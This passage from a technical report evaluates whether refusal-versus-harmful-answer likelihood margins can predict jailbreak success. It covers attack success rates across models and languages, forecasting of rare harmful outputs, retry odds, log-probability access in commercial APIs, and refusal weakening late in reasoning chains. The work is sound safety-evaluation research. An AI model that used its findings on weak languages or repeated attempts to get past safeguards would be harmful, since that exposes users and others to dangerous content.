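| | ASR | Odds of a higher harm rating, relative to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7% | 1.30 |
| Qwen Omni | 33.4% | 6.68 |
| Pixtral Large | 41.2% | 9.61 |

The models' order by ASR and by harm rating also changed in the same way between languages, with Pixtral the most harmful in English and Qwen the most harmful in Spanish. Some of this agreement is automatic because of how ASR is defined. The two measures could still disagree on other models, especially if one model gave many mildly harmful answers and another gave a few extreme ones.

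Human ratings contain errors too. The raters chose exactly the same number in 70.7% of comparisons in English and 73.7% in Spanish. For GPT-5, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.398 in English and 0.321 in Spanish. Ford and colleagues explain that alpha can be low when nearly all responses are harmless, even if raters mostly agree. The scarcity of harmful responses also limits any predictor of harm in a very safe model, because the ratings contain little real variation to predict.

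A test of margins against graded harm could adapt the statistical model that Ford and colleagues used. Let $Y_{ir}$ be the rating that person $r$ gives to the response to prompt $i$, and $M_i$ the preference margin for that prompt. For each threshold $k$ from 1 to 4,

$$\log \frac{P(Y_{ir} > k)}{P(Y_{ir} \le k)} = -\tau_k + b M_i + u_i + v_r.$$

The terms $\tau_k$ set how common each level of harm is, $u_i$ accounts for differences between prompts, and $v_r$ accounts for how strict or lenient each rater is. A negative $b$ would mean that larger margins go with less harmful responses.

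However, a margin could produce a negative $b$ just by separating refusals from all other responses. Repeating the analysis without the refusals would test whether the margin also predicts severity. It may not, because a pair of one refusal and one harmful answer mainly tests whether the model will comply, not how detailed its answer will be.

Zhao and colleagues and Park and colleagues compared their margins only with yes-or-no outcomes, while Ford and colleagues rated harm but measured no margins. Their results therefore do not show whether a smaller margin predicts more severe harm or only more frequent harm.

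## When can a margin add to attack tests or replace them?

A preference margin can help a tester decide where to run attack tests first, and it can give an early warning that training has changed a model. It can't replace attack tests for comparing models or certifying one for release, because both tasks depend on how often a model gives harmful responses.

| Task | What a margin can show | What only generated responses can show |
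|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training checkpoints | Whether the model scores the same pairs differently than before | Whether it refuses more or less often |
| Choosing languages to test first | Which languages have unusually small margins | How high the ASR is, and how many replies are harmful or merely unrelated |
| Comparing models | Very little, because the scales differ | Which model fails more often on the same prompts |
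| Certifying a model for release | A reason to test more before release | An upper limit on the failure rate for the kinds of attack tested |

### Where a margin can guide testing

Margins are easiest to interpret across checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training, because all the checkpoints split text into the same tokens and can score the same pairs. A developer could compute margins every few hundred training steps and run attack tests early if the margins drop. But a stable or rising margin doesn't justify skipping the scheduled tests. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, refusal rates fell sharply during training that widens the DPO margin.

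In the results from Zhao and colleagues, the two languages with the smallest margins also have the two highest ASRs in all three models. A tester who could run attack tests in only two of the six languages could therefore choose the right two by margin. However, these are always Bengali and Swahili, the two low-resource languages, so the tester could have chosen them without computing margins. The margin helps with the third choice, where it would correctly lead the tester to pick Korean over Arabic, which is in the same resource class.

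Certification requires an upper limit on the failure rate. If none of $n$ randomly sampled attacks succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is about $3/n$. A tester therefore needs about 300 attacks, all unsuccessful, to support a limit of 1%, and about 30,000 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. The limit covers only attacks like the ones sampled. A margin provides such a limit only if someone has already established how margins relate to failure rates for that model, and further training can change that relationship.

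### The cost of scoring and generating

Scoring is faster than generating, but it doesn't necessarily take less arithmetic. With a 50-token prompt and the 12-token refusal and 200-token harmful answer from the earlier example, scoring both responses requires processing 312 tokens, while generating a 200-token answer requires about 250.

Computing a margin saves time because the model processes all the tokens of each supplied response in one pass. Generating a response takes about 200 passes in sequence, because each new token depends on the previous ones. Generating many responses in parallel narrows the gap. Generation is also quick when the model refuses after 12 tokens.

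Scoring also avoids the need for a judge, which may be a person or a larger model than the one under test. But someone has to write and check preference pairs in every language. That work is easier to justify if the same pairs can be used for many checkpoints.

Generating responses from small open models already takes little time and electricity. Park and colleagues generated 240 responses from each of four models, at about 64 tokens per response, in 58 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They estimate that the run used 0.23 kilowatt-hours. The savings from a margin matter more for large models, human judges and tests that need hundreds of responses to each prompt.

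### What commercial interfaces return

Commercial interfaces return far less than a tester with the model's weights can compute. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but only for text that the model generates. The page lists no way to score an answer that the user supplies, so an outside tester can't use this interface to compute a margin between two fixed responses.

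Google introduced a similar option for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, according to *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025). LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, also gives a maximum of 20 tokens for Gemini in its documentation. A user of Google's developer forum reported that a newer Gemini interface lacks the option, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

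Anthropic offers an interface for software written to work with OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the interface silently ignores most unsupported settings. The Chinese version of the page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as "always empty". A tester who requested log-probabilities through this interface could therefore get a normal answer with no log-probabilities and no error message.

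Access may be more limited for reasoning models. In 2025, Microsoft listed log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. OpenAI warns that available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, neither that model nor GPT-6.1 Sol can run with reasoning turned off. If the restriction Microsoft described also applies to these models, outside testers can't get log-probabilities from them.

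Park and colleagues found in a simulation with Llama that 20 tokens are too few for the token margin. They kept only the most probable tokens at each position and recomputed the margin. With 20 tokens, no more than about 3% of the listed refusal and compliance tokens remained. The recomputed margin's correlation with the full margin was between −0.12 and −0.01, depending on the attack, and its sign was correct only 52% to 58% of the time. Even with 200 tokens, the correlation was between 0.04 and 0.47.

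A simpler measure could still work with 20 tokens. Let $S$ be the total probability of the refusal openings among the 20 tokens, and $T$ the total probability of all 20. The probability $P_{\mathcal{R}}$ that the response begins with a listed refusal token then satisfies

$$S \le P_{\mathcal{R}} \le S + (1 - T).$$

If $S$ is 0.90 and $T$ is 0.98, the probability is between 0.90 and 0.92. This range is narrow enough to be useful, but it applies only to the first token, which may not indicate whether the whole response is a refusal.

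### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. This figure assumes that the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. A model that always picks the most probable token would normally repeat its first answer, so the attack success rates that Park and colleagues measured with that method don't capture the risk from repeated attempts.

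Average margins can hide the prompts where repetition is most dangerous. Consider two models that can give only one safe and one harmful response to each prompt, so that the raw margin determines the chance of harm exactly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw margins | 10 on every prompt | 11 on 90% of prompts, 1 on the other 10% |
| Average margin | 10 | 10 |
| ASR with one attempt per prompt | 0.005% | 2.7% |
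| ASR with 100 attempts per prompt | 0.5% | 10.2% |

Nearly all of Model B's failures come from the prompts with a margin of 1, where each attack has a 27% chance of success. Testers who report margins should therefore publish the lowest ones as well as the average.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from likelihoods

Likelihoods can also help estimate how bad the worst prompts in a large set will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this and checked its forecasts against much larger sets of prompts. They call the chance that a prompt produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. If a model answers each of $n$ prompts once, and prompt $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

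$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This is the formula for repeated attempts with a different probability for each prompt. The result depends heavily on the largest probabilities, which a small test may not include. To estimate them, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that the statistical theory of extreme values allows. In that case,

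$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ reaches. They fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend the line to larger $n$.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third. Extrapolating this pattern predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least about 1.7%.

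For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for dangerous information on each of 19 subjects. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for sets of at least 10,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They compared their method, which extends the line through the highest scores, with one that fits a log-normal distribution to the whole sample.

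| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the large set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and some of the others were much further off. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

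In most of these tests, the outcome was itself a likelihood. Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a revealing word within it, because this takes a single pass through the model. They acknowledge that this probability excludes every other wording of the same information.

A smaller test came closer to real behaviour by sampling at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained the revealing word. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.172 on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5 75% of the time. This is better evidence than a comparison of likelihoods, although searching for a word is a crude way to classify responses.

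The method estimates the probability of harmful output without scoring a refusal, so it does not use a margin. It depends on the worst prompts instead of the average. A tester could try fitting the lowest margins in the same way, but would have to show separately that the resulting forecasts match generated responses.

Forecasts can make attack tests more efficient. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many test prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the highest probability found with one option was more than 100 times that found with the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

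The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or prompt sets more than about a thousand times larger than the sample. For certification, the method could extend an attack test to more prompts of the same kind, but it couldn't cover a new kind of attack.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model's final answer depends on the chain of thought before it. If $z$ is a chain of thought, the probability of a final response $y$ is

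$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

A tester can't add up every possible reasoning chain, so they have to choose which ones to use. Scoring the response without any preceding reasoning tests the model under a condition that may never occur in use. Scoring it after one sampled chain measures the margin for that chain only.

Averaging the margins over several chains can also mislead. Suppose a model again has only two possible final responses, with a raw margin of +10 after 90% of its chains and −10 after the other 10%. The average margin is 8, which would correspond to a 0.03% chance of harm if every chain had that margin. The actual chance is 10%. The tester should convert each margin into a probability before averaging. For real models, this requires a tested conversion.

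How much the choice of chain matters depends on the model, as the spread of the compliance scores from Yamaguchi and colleagues shows:

| Average standard deviation of scores | Reasoning varies | Reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

In GPT-OSS-20B, almost no variation remains once the reasoning is fixed, so a margin measured at the end of the reasoning might predict the answer well. In the two DeepSeek models, fixing the reasoning cuts the standard deviation by only about half, so the outcome is often still uncertain.

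The best position at which to measure the margin also differs between models. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, then regenerated responses from successive points in that reasoning. In the distilled Llama model, the first few sentences mostly determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually.

A margin measured in the middle of a reasoning chain could also be too optimistic, because the model's tendency to refuse may drop later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a probe that estimates this tendency from a model's internal activations. It reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models the score rises, levels off and then drops sharply at the end of the reasoning, while better-aligned models show little or no drop. This evidence is indirect for margins, since the probe doesn't use likelihoods.

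Neither study scored complete safe and harmful responses, so they don't show how well preference margins work in reasoning models. Margins also save less computation in these models. If a reasoning chain has 1,000 tokens and the final answer has 200, a tester who samples the chain and scores the answer still has to generate five-sixths of the text.

### A validation study

A researcher with access to open models could test whether margins add anything to what is already known about a language. Native speakers would write the preference pairs in each language, to avoid the effects of translation. For each prompt, they would write two refusals and two harmful answers, giving two separate margins. The correlation between these margins would indicate how much a margin depends on wording. The writers could keep the harmful answers general to avoid creating dangerous material, but the results might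 then not apply to detailed answers.

RefusEU, a dataset of refusal pairs in 12 European languages, could provide a second set. An automated process generated its questions, and a model with its safety mechanisms removed wrote the harmful answers, so it doesn't replace text written by native speakers. It also lacks Swahili and Bengali, where the existing evidence on margins is hardest to interpret.

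Each language would also need harmless control pairs and an accuracy score on a general knowledge test, as measures of language ability.

With the 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues used, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.57 between margin and ASR after controlling for accuracy, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a weaker correlation that reliably would take more languages.

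The researcher should choose the formula and any settings using some of the languages and models, then test them unchanged on the rest. Park and colleagues' results show why. They built word lists from the responses to particular attacks or models, and these lists separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of about 0.93 on the same kind of data. On other attacks and models, the average AUC was about 0.65.

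To measure the outcome, the researcher would have each model write perhaps ten responses to every prompt, both in its plain form and a disguised one. Two judge models from different developers would label each response as a refusal, a relevant harmful answer or an unrelated reply, and native speakers would check a sample. The researcher should report results for each judge separately, because in Park and colleagues' data the AUC of the crossing time ranged from 0.734 to 0.804 depending on the judge.

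The main analysis would compare two statistical models that predict whether a response is harmful. The baseline would use the language's resource class, the model's accuracy in that language and the margin on harmless pairs. The second would add the safety margin. If $p_0(o_i)$ and $p_1(o_i)$ are the probabilities that the baseline and the second model give to the observed outcome $o_i$ of response $i$, the average gain over $N$ held-out responses is

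$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_1(o_i)}{p_0(o_i)}.$$

A positive $G$ means that the safety margin improves prediction. If the baseline always gave the observed outcome a probability of 0.60 and the second model always gave it 0.66, $G$ would be about 0.095. To estimate the uncertainty in $G$, researchers should resample whole languages instead of individual responses, because responses in the same language are not independent.

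Testers also need to know whether the gain is large enough to change what they do. They could check by taking the 10% of prompts that each statistical model rates as most dangerous and counting the successful attacks in each set. If the set chosen with the margin contains no more successful attacks than the baseline's set, testers could rely on the baseline and skip writing safety pairs.
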